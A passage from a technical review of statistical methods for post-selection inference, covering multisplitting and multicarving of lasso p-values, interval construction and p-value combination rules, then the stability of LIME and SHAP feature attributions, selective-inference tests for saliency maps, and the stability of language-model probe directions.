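- B: 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

With ten splits, the search only has to check multiples of 0.1, because any γ in between gives the same quantile as the next multiple up, divided by a smaller number.

| γ | Q(γ) for A | Q(γ) for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.500 |
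| 0.5 | 0.040 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ_min = 0.05, the smallest value is 0.010 for both variables, so each has a combined p-value of 3.996 × 0.010 = 0.040. Both are significant at the 5% level, although A's p-value was below 0.05 in six splits and B's in only three. With γ_min = 0.3, the search starts at the third-smallest p-value, and the combined p-values are 2.204 × 0.0133 = 0.029 for A and 2.204 × 0.133 = 0.294 for B.

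### Correlated proxies and failed screening

Variable B could be a proxy, an inactive variable that correlates with an active one. In most splits the lasso keeps the active variable and B adds nothing. In a few splits it keeps B instead, and B is then highly significant because it absorbs the missing variable's effect. Schultheiss and colleagues warn that a low γ_min makes it easier for a proxy to pass. With 50 splits, a proxy can pass only if the lasso selects it in at least three splits when γ_min = 0.05, and in at least 15 when γ_min = 0.3. They found the default of 0.05 sometimes too optimistic, and also tested 0.3.

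The proof assumed that screening holds. Dezeure and colleagues show that if it fails in each split with probability δ, the family-wise error rate is at most α + Bδ. With α = 5%, 50 splits and δ = 1%, this bound is 55%, which is too high to be useful. For a fixed γ, the Markov argument gives another bound. The expected share of splits with a false rejection is at most αγ + δ, even if every split where screening fails produces one, so the error rate is at most α + δ/γ. With the same α and δ, this is 7% for γ = 0.5 but 25% for γ = 0.05. A lower γ therefore makes the test more vulnerable to failed screening, regardless of the number of splits.

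Without screening, the combined p-value tests whether the variable's coefficient is zero in all B submodels. A small p-value is evidence that the coefficient is nonzero in at least one of them. A proxy does have a nonzero coefficient in at least one submodel, so rejecting the hypothesis is an error only if a reader takes it as a claim about the full model.

### From splitting to carving

Multicarving replaces the least-squares test in each split with a carving test and combines the p-values in the same way. The same proof applies because it requires only that each split's p-value is valid. Schultheiss and colleagues use the more powerful selected-model test, which assumes screening.

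Carving also allows a larger selection part. Multisplitting requires the inference part to have more observations than Ŝ has variables, but multicarving requires this only of the selection part. The analyst can therefore select on 90% of the data, which makes screening more likely, and still have useful tests.

Multicarving takes a lot of computing time because the selected-model test estimates each p-value by simulation. With ten selected variables and γ_min = 0.05, the analyst needs about 16,000 simulated draws for every variable in every split before a p-value can be small enough to matter. Raising γ_min to 0.3 reduces the number to about 1,500. The analyst can also skip any variable selected in less than a share γ_min of the splits, since it cannot become significant.

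### Error rates and power in simulations

*P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* compared single splits with 50 combined splits on simulated data with 100 to 4,088 variables. The single split often exceeded its 5% family-wise error limit, sometimes by a wide margin, but multisplitting exceeded it in only a few settings. This is because a noise variable that is significant in one split is rarely significant in enough splits to be selected when they are combined. Multisplitting also usually found slightly more of the active variables.

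Another comparison shows that strict error control can leave many active variables undetected. The data had 100 observations of 200 variables, ten of them active with equal coefficients. With a strong signal, multisplitting selected 9.92 active variables and 0.04 noise variables on average. The adaptive lasso, a refinement of the lasso with no error guarantee, selected all ten active variables and an average of 30.66 noise variables. When the signal and noise had equal variance, multisplitting selected an average of 0.10 active variables, while the adaptive lasso selected 7.46 active variables and 21.70 noise variables.

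Schultheiss and colleagues tested multicarving on two main designs. The Toeplitz design has 100 observations of 200 variables, five of them active. The correlation between variables is 0.6 for neighbours, 0.36 for variables two places apart, and keeps falling with distance. The riboflavin design uses the real activity levels of 4,088 bacterial genes in 71 samples, with an outcome simulated from two randomly chosen genes. The team ran 200 simulations per setting with up to 50 splits, and varied the share of the data used for selection.

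In the Toeplitz design, because screening failed, neither single splitting nor single carving kept the error rate below 5% when selection used 50% or 75% of the data. On the riboflavin data, single carving met the 5% limit only when selection used at least 95% of the data.

The table gives each carving method's highest power across all selection shares. The first figure in each cell is the highest power among settings with an error rate of at most 5%. The second is the highest power after adjusting each test's threshold to make its error rate exactly 5%, which an analyst could not do with real data.

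| Design | Single carving | Multicarving, γ_min = 0.3 | Multicarving, γ_min = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz, correlation 0.3 | 79% / 84% | 75% / 90% | 74% / 90% |
| Toeplitz, correlation 0.6 | 59% / 67% | 51% / 73% | 50% / 61% |
| Toeplitz, correlation 0.9 | none / 4.5% | none / 5.2% | none / 5.2% |
| Riboflavin, 2 active genes | 42% / 46% | 60% / 71% | 69% / 75% |
| Riboflavin, 4 active genes | 2.6% / 4.8% | 6.5% / 6.9% | 5.5% / 7.8% |

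Single carving had the highest usable power in the easier Toeplitz designs. Multicarving's advantage there was a lower error rate, which raises its power in the adjusted figures. On the riboflavin data, where some genes have correlations of about 0.99, multicarving was clearly better even without the adjustment.

When neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9, screening held in only 7.9% of runs even when selection used all the data, and no carving method kept its error rate to 5%. When selection used half of the data, combining splits made errors more frequent: the error rate was 43% for single carving and 71% for multicarving with γ_min = 0.05. This fits the warning about proxies, since several splits can select the same wrong variable when correlations are this high.

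Schultheiss and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation and estimated the error variance in these simulations, so the simulations did not strictly meet the theory's assumptions. For the Toeplitz design with correlation 0.6, they also computed intervals widened to cover every submodel. In 1,000 runs, none of these intervals excluded zero, even when the researchers supplied the correct set of active variables.

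Schultheiss and colleagues call it "very plausible" that multicarving clearly increases replicability compared with single carving. Their evidence concerns error rates, power and intervals. They did not measure replicability directly, for example by comparing the variables the method reports from one fresh sample to another.

### Intervals from many splits

Dezeure and colleagues construct an interval for multisplitting by inverting the combined test. For each possible value c, the analyst tests in every split whether the coefficient equals c and combines the p-values as before. The 95% interval contains every c that the combined test does not reject at the 5% level.

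In terms of the individual splits, c is excluded if, for some γ between γ_min and 1, at least a share γ of the splits reject it at level

αγ / (1 − log γ_min)

With ten splits, γ_min = 0.3 and α = 5%, c is excluded if at least three splits reject it at the 0.68% level, at least five at the 1.13% level, or all ten at the 2.27% level. The other counts between three and ten have corresponding levels in between. A split that did not select the variable has a p-value of 1 for every c, so it never rejects.

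The interval therefore widens as the selection frequency falls. Suppose that every split that selects the variable gives the same estimate and standard error. If all ten splits select it, the combined interval extends 2.28 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This rises to 2.53 if five splits select it and 2.71 if three do. If only two do, the interval is infinite, because excluding a value requires three rejections. The interval widens further if the estimates differ between splits. With only three selecting splits, for example, all three must reject a value to exclude it.

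Schultheiss and colleagues use the same construction for multicarving, and they use the saturated test because it does not need screening. The interval should then have at least a 95% probability of containing the variable's submodel coefficients from all splits at once. It must be at least as long as the distance between the smallest and largest coefficients, so unstable selection makes it longer.

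Inverting the test guarantees coverage only if the submodel coefficient is the same in every split, and Schultheiss and colleagues do not give a full proof for other cases. In the earlier house example, the coefficient of the number of rooms was 0.8 when the lasso selected only that variable and 0 when the lasso also selected floor area. Suppose that half of the splits lead to each model, that each inference half has 100 houses, and that every estimate equals its target. Even with γ_min = 0.05, the splits that select only the number of rooms then reject every value below about 0.48, and the splits that also select floor area reject every value above about 0.46. Together they reject every value, so the interval is empty. An interval that reliably contained both coefficients would have to run from about −0.3 to 1.0.

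In the simulated Toeplitz design with correlation 0.6, the intervals were very conservative. Among variables selected in at least one split, the average false coverage rate was at most 0.63%, far below the permitted 5%. The table gives the median interval length for the first active variable, whose true coefficient was 1, with 50 splits and γ_min = 0.05.

| Share of data used for selection | Multisplitting | Multicarving |
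|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| 75% | 2.42 | 1.70 |
| 90% | 27.16 | 1.64 |
| 95% | not available | 1.68 |
| 99% | not available | 2.97 |

Carving has no advantage over splitting when selection uses half of the data. It helps when selection uses more of the data, which makes the submodels more alike. Splitting soon leaves too little data for inference in that case.

Many of the other intervals were infinite. With 50 splits and γ_min = 0.05, a variable's interval is infinite if only one or two splits select it. When selection used half of the data, at least 60% of the variables that any split selected had infinite intervals in a typical run.

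The 50 splits selected 96 distinct variables on average when selection used half of the data, but only 20 when it used 99%. This drop is weak evidence of replicability. With 100 observations, selection on 99% of the data omits only one, so any two splits share at least 98 of the observations used for selection. The lasso can hardly select very different variables from such similar data, but it could still select a different set from a fresh sample of 100 observations.

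### Testing groups of correlated variables

When several variables are nearly interchangeable, the analyst can test them as a group, with the null hypothesis that all their coefficients are zero. In each split, splitting applies a joint F-test to the selected members of the group, while carving tests the sum of their estimates, each multiplied by the sign the lasso gave it.

Suppose that X₁ is active and X₂ is a near-duplicate with no effect of its own. Over ten splits, the lasso selects X₁ alone five times and X₂ alone five times, and the selected variable always has an adjusted p-value of 0.004. With γ_min = 0.3, each variable has a combined p-value of 2.204 × 0.004/0.5 = 0.018, so the analyst reports both, and X₂ is a false positive. The group {X₁, X₂} has a p-value of 0.004 in every split and a combined p-value of 0.009. The analyst can correctly report that at least one of the two is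 active, regardless of which one the lasso selected in each split.

Schultheiss and colleagues tested groups of variables in two simulated designs with 500 variables. In one design, five variables had pairwise correlations of 0.8, and two of them were active. With 250 observations and coefficients of 0.2, multicarving detected the group in 99% of runs when selection used half of the data, compared with 84.5% for single carving. When no variable was active, both methods rejected the null hypothesis in at most 1.5% of runs.

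The other design had 26 active variables with very small coefficients, most of them in a group of 171 variables. With 250 observations and coefficients of 0.04, single carving detected the group in at most 68% of runs and multicarving in up to 76.5%. These multicarving results used 20 splits and a fixed γ of 0.05, which Schultheiss and colleagues chose because it worked well in these designs. Searching over γ performed clearly worse, and they expect somewhat lower power when an analyst cannot compare settings in advance.

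The choice of group affects whether the test is valid. Dezeure and colleagues simulated 100 observations of 500 variables, three of them active, in blocks of 20 correlated variables. They used a version of multisplitting to test the group of all inactive variables. At high correlations, the false rejection rate approached 100%, although the nominal level was 5%. This group contained proxies for the active variables but not the active variables themselves. A group that includes a proxy's whole block also includes the active variable, so rejection is correct.

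### Newer rules for combining p-values

The quantile rule is valid for any dependence between the p-values, which makes it very conservative for real splits. If every split includes in its model the earlier variable whose full-data estimate is 3 standard errors from zero, the variable's median p-value over many random splits is 0.034. Doubling the median gives 0.068, so the variable is not significant, although 59% of the individual splits have a p-value below 0.05.

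Twice the median is below 0.05 only when the full-data estimate is at least 3.17 standard errors from zero. If the variable has no effect, this happens in 0.15% of data sets, compared with the permitted 5%. The table compares the power of a single split, twice the median, and an ordinary test on all the data when the model is fixed.

| True effect, in full-data standard errors | Single split | Twice the median | Ordinary full-data test |
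|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 43% | 85% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% | more than 99% |

*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) reports real applications in which a single split likewise outperformed rules that allow for any dependence. It proposes estimating the dependence from the data instead. The analyst repeats the whole multisplitting analysis on many subsamples, then replaces the resulting test statistics with their ranks, rescaled to the distribution that a single split's statistic would have if there were no effect. Combining these rescaled values gives a reference distribution for the combined statistic. In the example, perfect calibration would recover the power of the full-data test, because with many splits the median depends only on the full-data estimate. However, the method's guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples.

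P-values can also be combined using averages instead of quantiles. Rüschendorf and, independently, Meng showed that twice the ordinary average of any set of valid p-values is a valid p-value, and that no smaller factor works in general. For the variable in the example, the average is about 0.083, so the combined p-value is 0.17. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) extends the result to other kinds of average.

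Some newer rules rely on p-values from random splits being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) proves this for its own repeated-splitting test. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), even when p-values are exchangeable, a rule that ignores their order must still multiply their average by at least 2. *Rank-transformed subsampling* points out that the dependence behind such negative results is unlikely with data splitting.

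Rules that use the order of the splits can do better. *Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) first converts p-values to e-values, which are non-negative quantities with an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. For the quantile rule, the e-value is 1/(αγ) if the p-value is at most αγ and zero otherwise. The test rejects if the average e-value reaches 1/α, which is the Markov argument in another form. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a stronger version of Markov's inequality, which limits the probability that the running average ever reaches 1/α. The analyst can therefore check the average after each split and reject if it ever reaches 1/α.

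This brings back some of the p-value lottery. Variable B in the earlier example has a combined p-value of 1 under the ordinary median rule. If its ten p-values are taken in random order, the sequential version rejects at the 5% level in 40% of the orders, including all those that start with 0.001 or 0.01. More splits would not help if the same share were favourable. The rule is valid as long as the analyst does not choose the order after seeing the p-values, but two analysts with the same data can still reach different conclusions.

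Other rules give more weight to the smallest p-values. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) tests which inputs matter to a prediction model, and typically uses only three to ten splits in large applications to limit computation. One of its rules searches every quantile, including the smallest p-value, and applies the correction factor 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B. For ten splits the factor is 2.93, so variables A and B both have a combined p-value of 0.029.

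*On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) combines p-values, including those from multiple splits, after transforming each p-value P into −1/log(1 − P), which is close to 1/P when P is small. Averaging the transformed values and converting the average back to a p-value gives 0.005 for A and 0.009 for B. A single very small p-value dominates the average, so this kind of rule offers little protection against a proxy selected in a few splits.

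### Majority votes and empirical intervals

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) combines intervals more directly, by keeping every value that lies in more than half of them. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most α, then by Markov's inequality the probability that at least half of them miss it is at most 2α. Combining 97.5% intervals from each split therefore gives an interval with at least 95% coverage.

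The intervals must all have the same target, but a variable's coefficient generally differs between submodels. If 60% of the splits select only the number of rooms and the other 40% also select floor area, the vote will typically produce an interval around 0.8 for the number of rooms. This interval describes the more common submodel, and a reader can't tell from it that the coefficient being estimated was 0 in 40% of the splits.

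The R package CIpostSelect (Diallo, 2025), last updated in November 2025, also uses repeated splits and votes. It selects variables on one part of the data, by the lasso or a stepwise search, and estimates their coefficients on the other part. The user then keeps either the most frequently selected model or every variable whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold, by default 50%. According to the manual, *Confidence Interval Post-Selection of Variable* (2025), the package calculates the intervals "empirically" from each coefficient's estimates across the splits. The manual gives no coverage theorem and cites no paper that proves one.

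The spread of the estimates across splits measures how much they vary between random divisions of one data set, which generally differs from how much they vary between samples. Suppose every split selects the same model, which includes the variable, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the estimates. With equal halves, this interval closely matches the ordinary full-data interval. If selection uses only a quarter of the data, the estimates from the remaining three quarters vary less, so the interval is 42% narrower and its coverage falls to about 74%. The coverage therefore depends on how the data are divided, even when selection plays no role.

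Selection adds another problem, because over many splits every observation influences which variables are selected. Suppose the lasso keeps a variable if the variable's estimate from the selection half is more than two full-data standard errors from zero. A noise variable then passes the 50% vote in about 4.6% of data sets. An interval that spans the middle 95% of the estimates from the splits that selected the variable excludes zero in about 63% of those data sets.

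## Feature attributions that change when the analysis is repeated

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains a single prediction of a model by fitting a lasso to artificial data and reporting the features the lasso selects. Its explanations can change between runs for the same reasons that lasso selections do. But part of this instability is easier to remove than in ordinary regression, because the analyst can generate as much artificial data as computing power allows.

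### How LIME selects features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. To explain why a classifier assigned a text to a category, the software takes these steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text, each without a random subset of the words.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the predicted probability of the category.
3. It gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original text and σ is a setting, so that copies close to the original count most.
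4. It fits a lasso with the presence or absence of each word as the candidate variables and the recorded probabilities as the outcome, and lowers the penalty until K words have entered.
5. It fits a weighted least-squares regression with those K words and reports their coefficients.

For images, the candidates are patches of similar pixels. For tables of numbers, the software draws random values around those of the case being explained.

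In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation exposed a flaw that the accuracy figure did not reveal, but it would have been less convincing if a second run had listed other words.

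A second run can select different features even though the outcome has no measurement error. A deterministic classifier always returns the same probability for the same altered copy of the input, but the lasso's selection depends on which copies the software draws. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weights made the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later experiments showed that it often isn't.

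### One prediction explained a hundred times

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to tell malignant from benign breast tumours. The data contained 30 measurements of each of 569 samples, and the model was about 95% accurate. They picked one test case at random and ran LIME on it 100 times with the same model and settings, each time generating 1,000 new synthetic points and selecting the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and the other two varied from run to run.

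They also compared the feature lists from 20 runs by their mean pairwise Jaccard index. The table gives the results for LIME and for S-LIME, their stabilised version, on a breast cancer case and a patient in intensive care. The intensive care model was a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which gave the lasso 600 candidate features.

| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
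|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the breast cancer case, every LIME run ranked the same two features highest, but not always in the same order. An index of 0.61 for the top feature means that one of them ranked first in 15 runs and the other in 5. For the sepsis patient, two five-feature lists typically shared only about two features.

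### Drawing enough synthetic points

S-LIME tests whether a rerun would probably select the same feature. At each step, the lasso adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the outcome that is still unexplained. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ measure this association for the two leading candidates, each as an average over n synthetic points. S-LIME accepts the leader if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z × √(2s²/n)

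where s² is the variance, from point to point, of the difference between the two associations, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance that a rerun reverses the order. The factor of 2 allows for sampling error in both the present run and the rerun.

If the gap is too small, the software calculates how many points would make it large enough, draws them and starts again. If the gap with 1,000 points is 0.8 times √(2s²/n), the software needs about 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or 4,200 points. A gap one tenth as large would require 100 times as many. If two features matter equally, no number of points is enough, so the analyst sets a maximum. Zhou and colleagues allowed 10,000 points for the breast cancer case and 100,000 for the sepsis patient. In the breast cancer case, two features with nearly equal effects still alternated in fifth place.

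The 5% applies to a single comparison, not to the whole list. S-LIME compares only the two leading candidates at each step and takes the earlier steps as given. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the leader with every remaining candidate, but they saw no loss of performance when comparing only the top two.

Generating more synthetic points takes only computing time. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 synthetic points, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image classifier. An analyst can therefore reduce the instability caused by sampling these points almost at will, except when features are tied. A geneticist with 115 bacterial samples cannot obtain thousands more so easily.

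The extra points contain information only about the trained model, not about tumours or patients. They make the explanation more reproducible, but cannot show whether a model trained on other patients would have the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues say that S-LIME addresses only the sampling error, not the effects of the analyst's settings or the choice of model. They replaced the random forest with a neural network and, separately, with a support vector machine, another type of classifier. Both were more than 90% accurate, but their stabilised explanations listed different features.

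The variation between identical runs also helps in judging whether a setting affects the results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how grouping numerical values into bins affects explanations. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs with identical settings, so an analyst who ran LIME only once with each coding of the values could not have distinguished the effect of binning from noise.

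### Explanations from different training samples

Measuring replicability requires retraining the model. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, did this for global importance scores, which rank features by importance across a whole data set. They tested six types of model with built-in scores, including the lasso and random forests, and eight methods for explaining trained models. For each of 13 classification and 13 regression data sets, they retrained the models on 100 random draws of 70% of the data and compared the rankings.

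They compared the top ten features mainly by average overlap, which gives more weight to the highest ranks. This measure averages the share of features that two lists have in common in their top one, top two and so on. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, D, the shares are 0, 1 and 2/3, so the average overlap is 0.56. They also computed the Jaccard index and a version of Kendall's tau, which compares the order of pairs of features.

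The scores varied widely between data sets and methods. Ridge regression scored 0.81 on data about gene activity in tumours but 0.22 on DNA sequencing data, although both sets had more features than observations. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the predictions deteriorate, scored above 0.9 on the sequencing data when used with a random forest. All the other methods scored below 0.3 on that data. Permutation importance with a random forest and the forest's built-in scores were also the most stable on average. Shapley values, another type of attribution, and explanations of neural networks were the least stable. Simple models had no general advantage. The default figures show ridge regression and a linear support vector machine as the linear methods, but not the lasso.

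Average overlap is not corrected for chance, so scores are hard to compare between data sets. Two random rankings of p features have an expected average overlap of 11/(2p) for the top ten. This is 0.34 for the 16 features of a data set on dried beans, but only 0.0004 for the 13,244 genes in the tumour data. A score of 0.4 would therefore be only slightly better than chance for the beans, but far better than chance for the genes. Any two training samples also shared about 70% of their observations, so fresh samples might give less similar rankings. The neural networks for classification went through the training data only twice, and better-trained networks might have more stable explanations.

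Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to stability. For each data set, Gan and colleagues fitted a line relating the methods' accuracy to the stability of their rankings. After correction for multiple tests, the relationship was significant in only two classification and two regression data sets. One of these four covered vitamin B2 production, where the neural networks did badly on both measures. For a given method, accuracy and stability were not significantly related across data sets either. Many of the fitted lines sloped upwards, and 13 data sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Even so, an analyst cannot infer stable explanations from accurate predictions.

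Models that make similar predictions can still have different explanations. Ridge regression and the support vector machine made the same prediction in about 92% of cases, but their feature rankings had an average overlap of only 0.34.

Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can also change the ranking of features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the top five features over 190 pairs of training runs. The mean Jaccard index was 0.80 and 0.76 for two models that combine decision trees, but 0.38 for a neural network. The choice of measure affected the conclusion. Over the full ranking of 47 features, a linear model was more stable than the tree models, whose many unimportant features changed places between runs.

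Gan and colleagues recommend that researchers report the stability of explanations alongside predictive accuracy. According to *RoSHAP* (2026), some studies already resample the data and report selection frequencies or the distribution of each feature's rank.

### Testing an attribution ranking

Stability scores describe how much explanations vary, but do not limit the probability of error. Some newer methods test the significance of attributions, including those from SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when the feature is added to each possible set of other features. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 such sets, so the software usually samples them at random and the scores vary between runs.

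Small changes in the scores can alter the explanation a reader sees. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that, by a standard distance measure, the scores from repeated runs almost never differed by more than a randomised baseline. But on one credit data set, the top three features differed by more than the baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons. For one neural network on that data set, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in up to 43% of comparisons.

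Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-ranked feature truly ranks first. They treat each score as a noisy estimate of a true score, the one that unlimited sampling would give. The null hypothesis is that at least one other feature has a true score at least as high as the top-ranked feature's. Because that feature was selected using the data, the test conditions on its ranking first and uses a truncated normal distribution, as data carving does.

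When the runner-up is the closest rival, the test reduces to an ordinary two-sided comparison of the top two scores. Suppose three features have scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22, each with a standard error of 0.02. The gap between the first two is 2.1 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.03 and verifies the top rank at the 5% level. The p-value for second place is 0.48, so the procedure stops without verifying it. If the estimates stayed the same, verifying second place would take nearly eight times as many samples. A related procedure tests whether the top K features are the right set, regardless of order.

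Goldwasser and Hooker tried both procedures on neural networks for five data sets. They chose 30 cases from each, ran two versions of SHAP 50 times per case, and treated the most common ranking as the truth. For every data set, version, procedure and error limit, the rate of wrongly verified results stayed within the limit even for the case with the most errors. But on a data set of German credit applicants, the procedure could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% level.

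An analyst who keeps sampling until the test succeeds would exceed the error limit, as would one who tries many data splits and reports the best. To avoid this, Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP discards the samples for any two features it fails to separate and draws a larger new set. It draws few extra samples for features whose ranks are already clear. Goldwasser and Hooker also applied the approach to LIME, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of selected features, and error rates again stayed within their limits.

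For explanations of single predictions, the guarantee covers only sampling randomness. Another model trained on the same applicants could have a different top feature, and that feature could also pass the test.

### Testing a highlighted region

A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for saliency maps of electrical brain recordings. Each recording covered ten short time windows from 28 scalp sensors, giving 280 segments to score.

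The null hypothesis is that the true average signal is the same in the high-scoring and low-scoring segments. An ordinary test is invalid because noise that raises the voltage in a segment can also raise its saliency score. Splitting the data is impossible because the map explains a single recording. The test therefore conditions on the map having selected these segments. It assumes normal noise with known variances and correlations. The map's scores are piecewise linear in the input, so the selection event again consists of linear inequalities, and the software can find every range of the test statistic that would have led to the same segments.

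In simulations with pure noise, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the conditional test kept them within its 5% limit. A test with a Bonferroni correction for every possible selection almost never rejected the null hypothesis. With 256 segments, each of which can be high-scoring, low-scoring or neither, the number of possible selections has 123 digits. On real recordings, the conditional p-values were generally small when the participant had seen an image known to cause a voltage shift, and large otherwise. The ordinary p-values tended to be small in both cases.

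This null hypothesis is about the recording, not the network. A faulty map that always highlighted the same sensors, regardless of what the network computed, would pass the test whenever those sensors recorded a voltage shift. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the highlighted segments differ from the others, but not that the network used them.

The same limitation affects related tests. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) compared a highlighted region with a reference input, conditional on that region having been selected. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, apply the approach to tissue images, where a model gives high scores to the patches it weighs most in detecting cancer. They test whether such a patch differs from similar normal tissue. They mention stains as one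 reason a harmless patch might get a high score, but a staining artefact is also a real difference between images, so it could produce a small p-value.

### Redundant inputs

Explanations that differ between trained models are not necessarily wrong. Suppose that two inputs are near-duplicates with an average of zero, and both equal 2 for the case to be explained. Three models predict the same outcome from them:

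| Model | Prediction | SHAP score of X₁ | SHAP score of X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each attribution correctly describes its own model. Zhou and colleagues similarly write that there may be no "universal truth" to the explanation of a case, because models can use different correlations in the data. Redundancy might also explain some of the low scores in Gan and colleagues' study, since their measures do not count near-duplicate features as matches. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives a possible example from heart disease data. Two blood pressure measurements were the most important predictors in one model of an ensemble but ranked at the bottom in some others.

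This defence does not apply to disagreements between runs on one trained model. Once the model, the case and the settings are fixed, LIME and SHAP each have a single set of true scores, which every run estimates. If two runs give different top-five lists, at least one is wrong unless features are tied.

For retrained models, the defence holds only if readers take the attribution as describing one model. A bank that has to explain why its model refused a loan needs an accurate account of that model, even if another model would have used a different input. A geneticist who uses the ranking to decide which genes to study needs it to hold for other models and samples too. An attribution can be correct for the model that training happened to produce and still be misleading about the outcome, which resembles the difference between a submodel coefficient and a full-model coefficient.

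An analyst can sometimes satisfy both readers by reporting redundant inputs as a group. In the table, the scores of X₁ and X₂ add up to 2 for all three models, whichever input the model uses. A test of their order could never succeed for the third model, where the two scores are tied. *MinShap* (2026) instead adapts Shapley values to select features when some are redundant. In its simulations, the selections were about as stable as those from stability selection and took less computing.

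## Probes and sparse autoencoder latents reported as explanations

Researchers usually report how accurately a probe predicts a property, but many also interpret the probe itself. They take its weights as the direction in which the model represents the property, or they name the few units with the largest weights. Many directions can classify the same examples correctly, so the direction can vary even when the accuracy is stable.

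### Accuracy and direction

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes to tell moral from neutral sentences in OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. There was a separate probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, at each of 16 layers. Each probe had 32 sentence pairs, or 64 training examples of 2,048 activations each. With so many more activations than examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe's weights can also change by any vector at right angles to all 64 examples without changing any training prediction, and such vectors form a space of at least 1,984 dimensions.

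For every kind of concern, the probe at the best layer also classified all 16 held-out examples correctly. To check whether the directions were stable, Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 bootstrap samples of the 32 pairs, retrained the probe on each, and computed the cosine between the new direction and the original one. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction counted as stable if the average cosine exceeded 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37°.

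In the first six layers, most directions fell short of this, with averages between 0.74 and 0.80. In the other ten layers, all but one direction passed. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, 110 of 192 directions passed and the rest scored between 0.72 and 0.80.

A cut-off of 0.8 is less strict than it looks, because each bootstrap sample contains about 64% of the original pairs. If the activations are pure noise and the direction is the difference between the two class averages, the average bootstrap cosine is still about 0.71. With the same noise, it is about 0.80 for a classifier that maximises the margin between the classes, because such a classifier ignores repeated examples. The study's probes match neither case exactly, and their accuracy on new sentences shows that they contain real signal. But without a comparison to probes trained on shuffled labels, a bootstrap cosine near 0.8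 is weak evidence of a stable direction. For a difference of averages, it implies that two fresh samples of 32 pairs would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.4.

The direction also depends on the method and the source of the sentences. On the same data, the trained weights and the difference of averages had cosines between 0.67 and 0.72. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions in the larger model from 30 moral scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. These directions had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21 with the original ones. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, so the two sets are related but far from the same. With five scenarios for each kind of concern, sampling noise probably explains part of the difference.

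### Directions that depend on the prompt

A bootstrap varies only the sampled examples, but the wording a researcher chooses for all of them can matter more. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. The direction of such a probe is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use.

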